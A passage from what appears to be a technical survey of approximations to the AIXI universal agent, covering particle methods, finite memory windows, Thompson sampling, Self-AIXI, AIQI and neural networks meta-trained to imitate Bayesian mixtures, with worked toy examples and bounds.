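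In 2018, Biehl and colleagues knew of no study of how approximating the predictive factor scales, but expected it to behave much like approximating the posterior factor. They also noted that active inference differs from a standard variational problem because it adds a second term to the free energy. This term pulls a distribution over action sequences towards the sequences that score highly under the current approximation. The parameters $\phi$ then determine both the approximation and the target, so coordinate ascent may fail, although gradient descent may still work.

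### Particles

A particle method represents the posterior by a sample of concrete hypotheses. For the toy agent with an unknown $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each particle is a value of $\theta$ and a current mode. In each cycle the agent does three things:

1. It moves every particle forward by drawing a new mode at random, using the action and that particle's $\theta$.
2. It weights each particle by the probability that its mode gave to the percept.
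3. It draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to these weights, so good particles are copied and poor ones disappear.

With $N$ particles, this takes about $N$ steps per cycle, however long the history is. The particles can represent any correlation, including the one the product distribution missed. With 1,000 independent particles, the estimate of a probability near 0.2 would usually be within 0.025 of the correct value.

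Resampling causes a problem because $\theta$ never changes. Copies of a particle soon have different modes, because each flips at random, but they keep the same $\theta$ forever. Resampling can therefore remove values of $\theta$ but never add new ones. Even if the percepts carried no information, so that all the weights were equal, about 632 of 1,000 original values would survive the first round of resampling, about 20 would survive 100 rounds, and two or three would survive 1,000 rounds. Unequal weights usually make values disappear faster. The agent ends up certain of a single value, and later evidence cannot correct that value if it is slightly wrong.

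When the model class is large, the initial sample may already lack the true hypothesis. If the agent draws 1,000 particles from a million equally likely candidates, it misses the true one 99.9% of the time. To have a good chance of including a program with prior weight $2^{-100}$, it would need about $10^{30}$ particles. The bound on prediction error for such a program was only 69 because the exact mixture gives it some weight from the beginning, whereas a sample gives most hypotheses none.

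One repair is to add a little random noise to $\theta$ after each round. This restores variety, but it amounts to assuming that $\theta$ drifts, so the agent gives old evidence less and less weight. The agent can also store counts in each particle instead of a fixed $\theta$, as Katt and colleagues do with their hyperstates. Each particle then represents a distribution over $\theta$, but after many rounds all the particles descend from a few early ones and share the same account of the early cycles. A third option is to generate fresh particles and test them against the full history, which takes longer as the history grows.

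### Memory windows

An agent can also ignore everything before the last $n$ cycles. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) explains that this requires an assumption about the environment, because important information could otherwise lie arbitrarily far in the past. The usual assumption is filter stability, which roughly means that two agents with different initial beliefs about the hidden state will come to agree about it if they take the same actions and receive the same percepts.

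Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, build a policy on this idea for an agent that knows its environment. They fix one guess about the hidden state $n$ cycles ago and compute the belief that each possible window would produce from it. These beliefs become the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, with each new belief rounded to the nearest one on the list. There are at most

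$$|X|^{n+1}\,|A|^n$$

windows, so the work does not grow with the agent's age but grows exponentially with the window. For the toy machine, that is about 2.1 million windows for $n = 10$ and 2.2 trillion for $n = 20$. Kara and Yüksel suggest leaving out windows that are very unlikely to occur.

The error depends on how fast the wrong initial guess stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel use a theorem that bounds the expected distance between the two beliefs after $n$ cycles by $2\alpha^n$, on a scale from 0 to 2, where

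$$\alpha = (1 - \delta_T)(2 - \delta_Q)$$

Here $\delta_T$ measures how much the distributions of the next state overlap for different current states, in the worst case over pairs of states and over actions, and $\delta_Q$ does the same for the percepts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially as the window lengthens. Suppose the toy agent knows that its button is live, and that the flip probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Then $\delta_T = 0.6$, $\delta_Q = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.64$, so the bound after ten cycles is about 0.02.

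For the original machine, $\delta_T$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 1.28, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Two different initial beliefs about this machine still converge, however. Every percept changes the log-odds of the good mode by the same amount for both beliefs, and every wait or press then shrinks the gap between their log-odds by at least 20%. If one agent starts out 99% sure of the good mode and another 99% sure of the bad mode, their probabilities for the good mode differ by less than 0.03 after 20 cycles. The condition $\alpha < 1$ is therefore sufficient for this convergence but not necessary.

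Some conditions require noisy percepts because an informative percept can magnify a small difference between two beliefs. In the same machine, if two agents give the good mode probabilities of 0 and 0.1, then wait and get a coin, their probabilities become 0.31 and 0.47, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.16. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) proves that the error in the optimal value falls exponentially with the window length if any two beliefs move closer by a fixed proportion after every action and percept. According to *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), filter stability requires both well-mixed transitions and sufficiently noisy observations. But informative percepts also reveal the state, and under the observability condition of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi they make old percepts matter less.

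Small errors in belief must also cause only small losses of reward. The theorem Kara and Yüksel use for this step requires a discount factor below $1/(4c+1)$, where $c$ limits how strongly the distribution of the next belief depends on the current one. Their general bounds on $c$ are never below 1, so an agent that relied on them would need a discount factor below 0.2 and would give little weight to rewards beyond the next cycle. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the exponential decay to problems with constraints, where an agent using a short window can also misjudge which policies are allowed.

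None of these conditions covers unknown parameters. If the agent doesn't know whether the button is live, the type of button is part of the hidden state and never changes. States with different types of button never lead to the same next state, so $\delta_T = 0$ and $\alpha$ cannot be below 1. An agent with a ten-cycle window would keep forgetting what it had learned about the button. Context trees avoid this by using a window only to select a context and taking the counts at each node from the entire history.

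### Forgetting gradually

The agent can gradually forget old observations by multiplying its counts by a number slightly below 1 before each update. A factor of 0.99 keeps the total from exceeding 100. Biehl and colleagues suggest some form of forgetting to stop the past that variational inference must process from growing forever.

Fading helps when the environment changes. In the earlier example of a button that breaks after 500 visits to a context, a fading factor of 0.99 reduces the number of further visits before the estimate falls below one half from about 500 to about 69. But the agent never finishes learning. Its estimate of a constant probability of 0.5 keeps fluctuating by about 0.035, because it always relies on roughly the last hundred observations. The bounds on total prediction error for exact Bayesian agents no longer apply.

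### Thompson sampling

Instead of simplifying the posterior, an agent can draw one environment from it and act as if that environment were true. This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version for history-based agents:

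1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover all but a small share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight.
3. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and draw again.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, the agent keeps each policy for 459 cycles. The share $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent keeps later policies for longer.

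Thompson sampling reduces the computation needed for planning. With a million candidates and a horizon of ten, it needs one prediction at each branch of the toy agent's tree instead of a million, or about 1.4 million in total instead of 1.4 trillion. The reduction is larger still if every candidate is a Markov decision process, because the agent can then plan for the sampled candidate by backward induction, while planning for the whole set can be PSPACE-hard. Learning takes as much computation as before, since the agent still needs a posterior to draw from.

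Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in a countable class,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible value from the current history onwards and $V^{\pi_T}_\mu$ is the value of Thompson sampling. The environment may be random and partly hidden, and the next percept may depend on the entire history. The proof requires that the class contains the true environment with positive prior weight, that rewards are bounded and that the discount weights have a finite sum. It gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

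An exact Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, according to a theorem by Laurent Orseau that Leike cites. Orseau attributes this to the "good enough effect", in which the agent at some point judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any better option that opens up later. In his example, the agent's value is then 1/2 below the best possible in every later cycle, on a scale where the maximum is 1. A Thompson sampler keeps drawing environments in which the unexplored option is valuable, and tests them by acting as if they were true.

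Thompson sampling can make up for a short horizon. In the earlier example of two machines, an expectimax agent with a horizon of eight never tried the second machine, which had a 0.1 probability of being better. A Thompson sampler that draws a new environment in every cycle tries it after about ten draws on average, even with a horizon of one.

But the agent never chooses an action to learn which environment it is in, because it plans as if the environment it has drawn were the true one. In a single round of the tiger problem, where the two candidates are "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", the agent draws one and immediately opens the door that is safe in that candidate. Its expected reward is $-45$, whereas listening twice first would give it 2.975. The agent can still plan around uncertainty within a candidate. If each candidate included the tiger's position as a hidden state,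 the agent would listen, because the best policy for that candidate would take the uncertainty about the position into account.

Leike gives an example in which Thompson sampling explores too much. One lever always gives a reward of $1 - \varepsilon$. Of the $n$ other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. For small $\varepsilon$, a Bayesian agent keeps pulling the first lever. Thompson sampling never pulls it, and tries about $n/2$ of the others before finding the best one. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and 100 pulls, the Bayesian agent loses 0.5 compared with always pulling the best lever, while a Thompson sampler that resamples after every pull loses about 50. If the sampler kept each policy for 459 cycles, it would pull each useless lever it tried 459 times.

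The convergence also holds only on average. Leike describes an environment in which the agent can never rule out that a hidden path has just opened. It therefore keeps checking forever, though less and less often, and loses a fixed share of the value each time.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent avoids traps. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, so an agent counts as optimal once it is in a trap where no action gives any reward. To bound the total reward lost since the beginning, Leike assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from any mistake, with a loss of reward that becomes negligible over time. Under this assumption, and some conditions on the discounting, the average loss per cycle goes to zero. The assumption is very strong with geometric discounting, because the horizon never grows and the agent must be able to recover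 more and more quickly.

For AIXI's class, even whether sampling one environment makes planning easier depends on the prior. The class contains the mixture $\xi$ itself, and Leike notes that a prior may give $\xi$ nearly all the weight. That weight never changes, because $\xi$ always predicts exactly as well as the class's weighted average. With such a prior, the agent would draw $\xi$ almost every time and again have to plan for the whole mixture.

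## Predicting returns instead of searching

Thompson sampling reduces planning to one environment at a time, but the agent still has to plan. It can avoid the search tree by predicting how much reward each action will bring, given how it will itself behave afterwards. This prediction is an average over possible futures, so the agent does not have to find the best action at every later step, the requirement that makes the expectimax tree so hard to sample.

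### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues proposed an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give the definition as

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

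$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h_{<t})\, Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}, a_t)$$

Here $\omega$ is the posterior weight of a policy, and $Q^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward for taking $a_t$ and then following $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. A policy gains weight when it assigned high probability to the action the agent took. In each cycle, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi$.

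A task from one of Kim and Lee's proofs shows how predicting returns replaces search. In a version with rounds of three cycles, pressing a button in every cycle gives a reward of 1 at the end of the round, waiting in the first cycle gives 0.3 whatever follows, and anything else gives nothing. Suppose the agent knows these rules but predicts a 50% chance that it will press in each later cycle. It then values a first press at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so it waits. Expectimax would value the first press at 1, because it assumes the best action in every later cycle.

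If Self-AIXI presses once by accident, it correctly presses twice more, because a second press is worth 0.5 while waiting is worth nothing, and after two presses a third is worth 1. The agent also learns from its own actions. With the KT estimator, its predicted chance of pressing at each of the two later steps rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so in the next round a first press is worth about 0.56 and the agent presses deliberately. Without the accident it would wait forever, since it would never see what it does after a first press.

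Averages are also much easier to estimate than alternating averages and maximums. By a standard bound, about 740 simulated futures per action are enough to estimate the average return with an error of at most 5% of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence, whatever the horizon. With a horizon of 30, the toy agent would predict about 44,000 cycles instead of evaluating $10^{18}$ leaves. However, the simulations estimate the agent's own expected performance, not the best possible performance.

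Researchers have disagreed about whether Self-AIXI eventually matches AIXI. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports a proof by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's. Kim and Lee object that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a theorem that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Kim and Lee repair the result by making the agent take a random action with a small probability $\tau$. The agent's loss then eventually stays below a limit that depends on $\tau$, if the environment class contains the true environment and the policy class contains the agent's own policy.

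The condition on policies is awkward because the agent's policy depends on its own predictions of that policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* analyses Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, which also lets several universal agents predict one another.

### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to simulate its futures. Kim and Lee also remove this model in AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that predicts its return directly from the history and the action it is considering. AIQI is the first agent proved to be asymptotically near-optimal in general environments without using an environment model.

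The return over a horizon of $h$ cycles, with rewards between 0 and 1, is

$$R_{t,h} = (1-\gamma)\big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}\, r_{t+h-1}\big)$$

and AIQI rounds it down to one of $M$ levels:

$$z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,h}\rfloor}{M}$$

If the toy agent gets a coin, then nothing, then another coin, its return with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $h = 3$ is 0.625, which becomes 0.6 when $M = 10$.

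The agent learns to predict $z_t$ from earlier examples, but the most recent returns are still incomplete. With a horizon of three, the return for cycle 9 includes the rewards of cycles 10 and 11. AIQI therefore inserts a return into its history only once every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $h$, and keeps $N$ separate predictors so that every cycle has one. With $N = h = 3$, the predictor for cycle 10 uses the returns from cycles 1, 4 and 7, the last of which was complete after cycle 9.

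Each predictor $\psi$ is a Bayesian mixture of candidate return predictors. The weights change by the same rule as the weights on environments, except that the evidence consists of returns instead of percepts. In each cycle, AIQI does the following:

1. It selects the predictor for this cycle and inserts the completed returns into the history.
2. For each action $a$, it computes the expected return $\hat Q(h_{<t}, a) = \sum_z z\,\psi(z \mid h_{<t}a)$.
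3. With probability $1-\tau$, it takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
4. It adds the action and the new percept to the history.

Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings give

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\mathrm{AIQI}}_\nu(h_{<t})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability 1 in every environment $\nu$ of the class. The settings are

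$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma^h \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad N \ge h + \frac{\ln(\varepsilon/5)}{\ln\gamma}$$

AIXI has no such guarantee. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter showing that no deterministic policy can achieve this for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. As with Thompson sampling, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap can still count as optimal.

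The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that each predictor's class contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, which itself depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles again satisfy this condition. The proof first shows that the predicted returns converge to the true ones, so that in each cycle the agent takes nearly the best action given how it will behave later. Let $\delta_1$ be the remaining loss from a single choice. The total loss is at most $\gamma^L$ plus the discounted sum of the expected $\delta_1$ over the next $L$ cycles of a better plan, so if the loss at every step is small, the total loss cannot be large.

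### Where the cost reappears

Suppose there are two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the permitted loss is 10% of the largest possible value. The theorem then requires $M = 1{,}000$ levels, so AIQI computes 2,000 return probabilities per cycle, 1,000 for each action. For the toy agent, an exact search with the same permitted loss has about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ leaves. With AIQI, the number of possible percepts no longer affects how many futures the agent must consider, and the number of return probabilities grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

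The agent needs more experience instead. In this example $h$ is 66 and $N$ is 104, so each of the 104 predictors receives only one return every 104 cycles. The agent takes a random action about once in 1,000 cycles. To rule out a better plan that the agent follows only by chance, the proof uses sequences of 39 actions, in which any given random action has a probability of 1 in 2,000. Its guarantee therefore applies only once the predictors' error has fallen below about $10^{-129}$. Real agents may do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. If only one secret sequence of actions earns a reward, an agent with an accurate model can compute that sequence, whereas AIQI has to find it by chance.

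The returns AIQI learns to predict also change over time, because they depend on its behaviour, which improves as it learns. Old returns may therefore be poor evidence about the value of an action now. The problem is serious when the records come from someone else. In the task with three presses, suppose another player's first press led to the full reward only 15% of the time. AIQI learns from those records that a first press is worth 0.15 and waiting is worth 0.3, so it waits. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way however long the records are, while AIXI learns the optimal behaviour from any records that allow some policy to do so.

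AIQI does not make universal prediction computable either. A mixture over all computable return predictors runs into the same halting problem as a mixture over environments, and the reflective oracle is at best limit computable. Any version that can be run has to use a smaller class of predictors.

### AIQI against MC-AIXI

Kim and Lee built such a version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict the bits of the return. They compared it with MC-AIXI on three of the tasks Veness and colleagues had used, with eight random seeds per experiment.

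| | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| horizon | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| context depth | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| levels of return (AIQI-CTW) | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| simulations per cycle (MC-AIXI) | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| cycles (AIQI-CTW) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| cycles (MC-AIXI) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI for a given amount of running time on all three tasks. It chose each action much faster, so it could gather more experience in that time. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, and these tests used far lower settings than Veness and colleagues needed.

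These tasks also need little search, since planning without a tree had worked almost as well on them as planning with one. The extended tiger problem, where the tree made a large difference, would be a harder test for AIQI. The experiments also set $N = h$, which omits the extra cycles that the optimality proof requires.

### Paying for inference during training

AIQI removes the search but still needs a good predictor. A neural network can learn to imitate the Bayesian mixture, which moves most of the cost of inference into a single training run. The method is known as meta-learning:

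1. Draw an environment at random from the prior.
2. Generate a sequence from it.
3. Adjust the network to give the sequence a higher probability, and repeat with a new environment.

The training objective is the log-loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the network gave to each sequence. For a network $\rho$ this equals

$$H(\xi) + \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, which the network cannot change. The second is zero only if the network's predictions equal the mixture's. If a network trained perfectly on simulated toy machines were given the toy agent's first two cycles, it would predict a coin after a press with probability 0.615, without computing a posterior. The method works because sampling from a mixture is easy even when summing over it is hard.

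*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five types of network in three sizes, each trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. One set of sequences came from random context trees up to 24 levels deep, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the exact predictions almost perfectly. So did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

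For another training set, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. A network trained on such data approaches Solomonoff's mixture as the limits on program length, running time and output grow, but only if it can represent the mixture and learns it during training. Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold by sampling from a learned distribution, and they prove that changing the sampling distribution keeps the mixture universal as long as every program remains possible.

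Nobody can compute the exact answer for these programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound based on the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat the bound, but it is too loose to show how close they came to Solomonoff's mixture. The Transformers also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks absent from their training data, such as reversing a string.

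After training, a prediction takes one pass through the network, however many environments the prior covers. But a pass can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps. A straightforward way of imitating programs that run for $s$ steps would need $s$ layers, although networks can sometimes find shortcuts.

### Small average errors and rare environments

A trained network only approximates the mixture, and the approximation can destroy the guarantee that made the mixture attractive. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, suppose that the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is at most $\eta$ bits. They prove that in an environment with prior weight $w$, the network's total expected squared error is at most

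$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

For the exact mixture, the limit is $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 14 when $w = 2^{-20}$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the limit rises to about 1,170. For $w = 2^{-100}$ and the same $\eta$, it is more than $10^{27}$.

Li and Teng also show that the term $\eta/w$ is unavoidable in the worst case, so a predictor that does well on average can still do very badly in rare environments. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million. A predictor could replace its next 1,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips and lose at most 0.001 bits on average over the training distribution. In a deterministic environment that always produces this opening, the coin flips add 500 to the total squared error. The extra error averaged over environments drawn from the prior is still at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about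 0.0007.

The hard cases in the NP-hardness proof for approximate inference are also rare in this way, because the critical observation may occur only once in $2^{100}$ samples. A training set of 64 million sequences would almost certainly not contain it, and a wrong prediction in that case would hardly affect the loss.

A designer can limit the error on an important family of environments by training on it more often. With $\eta = 0.001$, raising the family's share of the training data from $2^{-20}$ to 1% lowers Li and Teng's bound on the extra error from about 940 to about 6, as long as the network fits the new training data as well as it fit the old. But the designer has to know in advance which environments matter.

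### Outside the training distribution

When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the context-tree sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs got only moderately worse, whereas context tree weighting works at any length. The Transformers' failure probably has to do with how they encode positions in a sequence, since the later positions never occurred in training.

Other experiments found milder departures. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a Transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator in cases where the exact answer could be computed, and found the two very close. On longer sequences, the network behaved as if it had raised the likelihood to some power, which changes how much each observation counts. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the network example datasets that convey the prior. It reports that the predictions match exact Bayesian ones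 and remain accurate under controlled changes to the prior.

Departing from Bayes' rule can even help. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), networks had to infer a direction in space after training only on directions from one part of a sphere. The exact Bayesian estimator gives directions outside that part zero probability, so it can never output one. The networks did better than the estimator on these new directions because they had not fully learned the Bayesian solution.

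No one can compute the correct posterior for a large language model. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that experiments on natural language therefore cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) adds that a good average loss does not distinguish them either. One indirect test relies on a property of exact Bayesian agents, which cannot expect their beliefs to shift in a particular direction. For example, before its first press, the toy agent gives the live button a probability of 0.5, and the two equally likely updates, to 0.644 and 0.356, average to 0.5. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites a study by Falck and colleagues that found systematic violations of a related property in language models.

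*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the stronger objection that a network can compress data well by exploiting statistical regularities, without weighting programs by their length. Good compression is therefore weak evidence that the network approximates Solomonoff's mixture. Comparing a network directly with an exact mixture avoids this objection, but this is possible only for classes where the exact mixture is already feasible to compute.

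### From prediction to action

Networks can also learn to predict the results of a search. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million chess games. Before training, the chess engine Stockfish had to search to evaluate each position or move. The trained networks played strong chess without searching, even in positions they had never seen, though not as well as Stockfish.

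Imitating recorded behaviour is riskier. Suppose a network learns the tiger problem from records of experts who knew where the tiger was. Whenever an expert opened the left door, the gold was behind it. If the network now opens the left door at random, it will confidently predict gold, although the chance is only one half, because it treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it. AIXI avoids this mistake because its weights change only in response to percepts. A network can learn to avoid it by acting and observing the consequences, but that requires an environment or a simulator.

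*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes agents that treat their own actions as evidence. They use a single mixture over "universes" that contain the agent to predict both actions and percepts. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, its own decision to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate. This inference is sound because the two agents decide in the same way, whereas the network in the tiger problem does not share the experts' knowledge.

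The paper presents this as a useful model of current AI agents, since language models also predict both actions and percepts. It criticises the usual practice of using a trained predictor only as a policy's starting point, which reinforcement learning then adjusts using past results. The agents it proposes would keep using the predictor to anticipate the future, and choose actions by planning or by learning a policy from those predictions. Their idealised versions also need reflective oracles.

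In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that most of AIXI's work could in principle move into the predictor. They describe training on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, and suggest adding explicit search and planning on top. They consider it an open question how far current agents already approximate this design, and they call the argument that it could lead to superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive. They note that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence.
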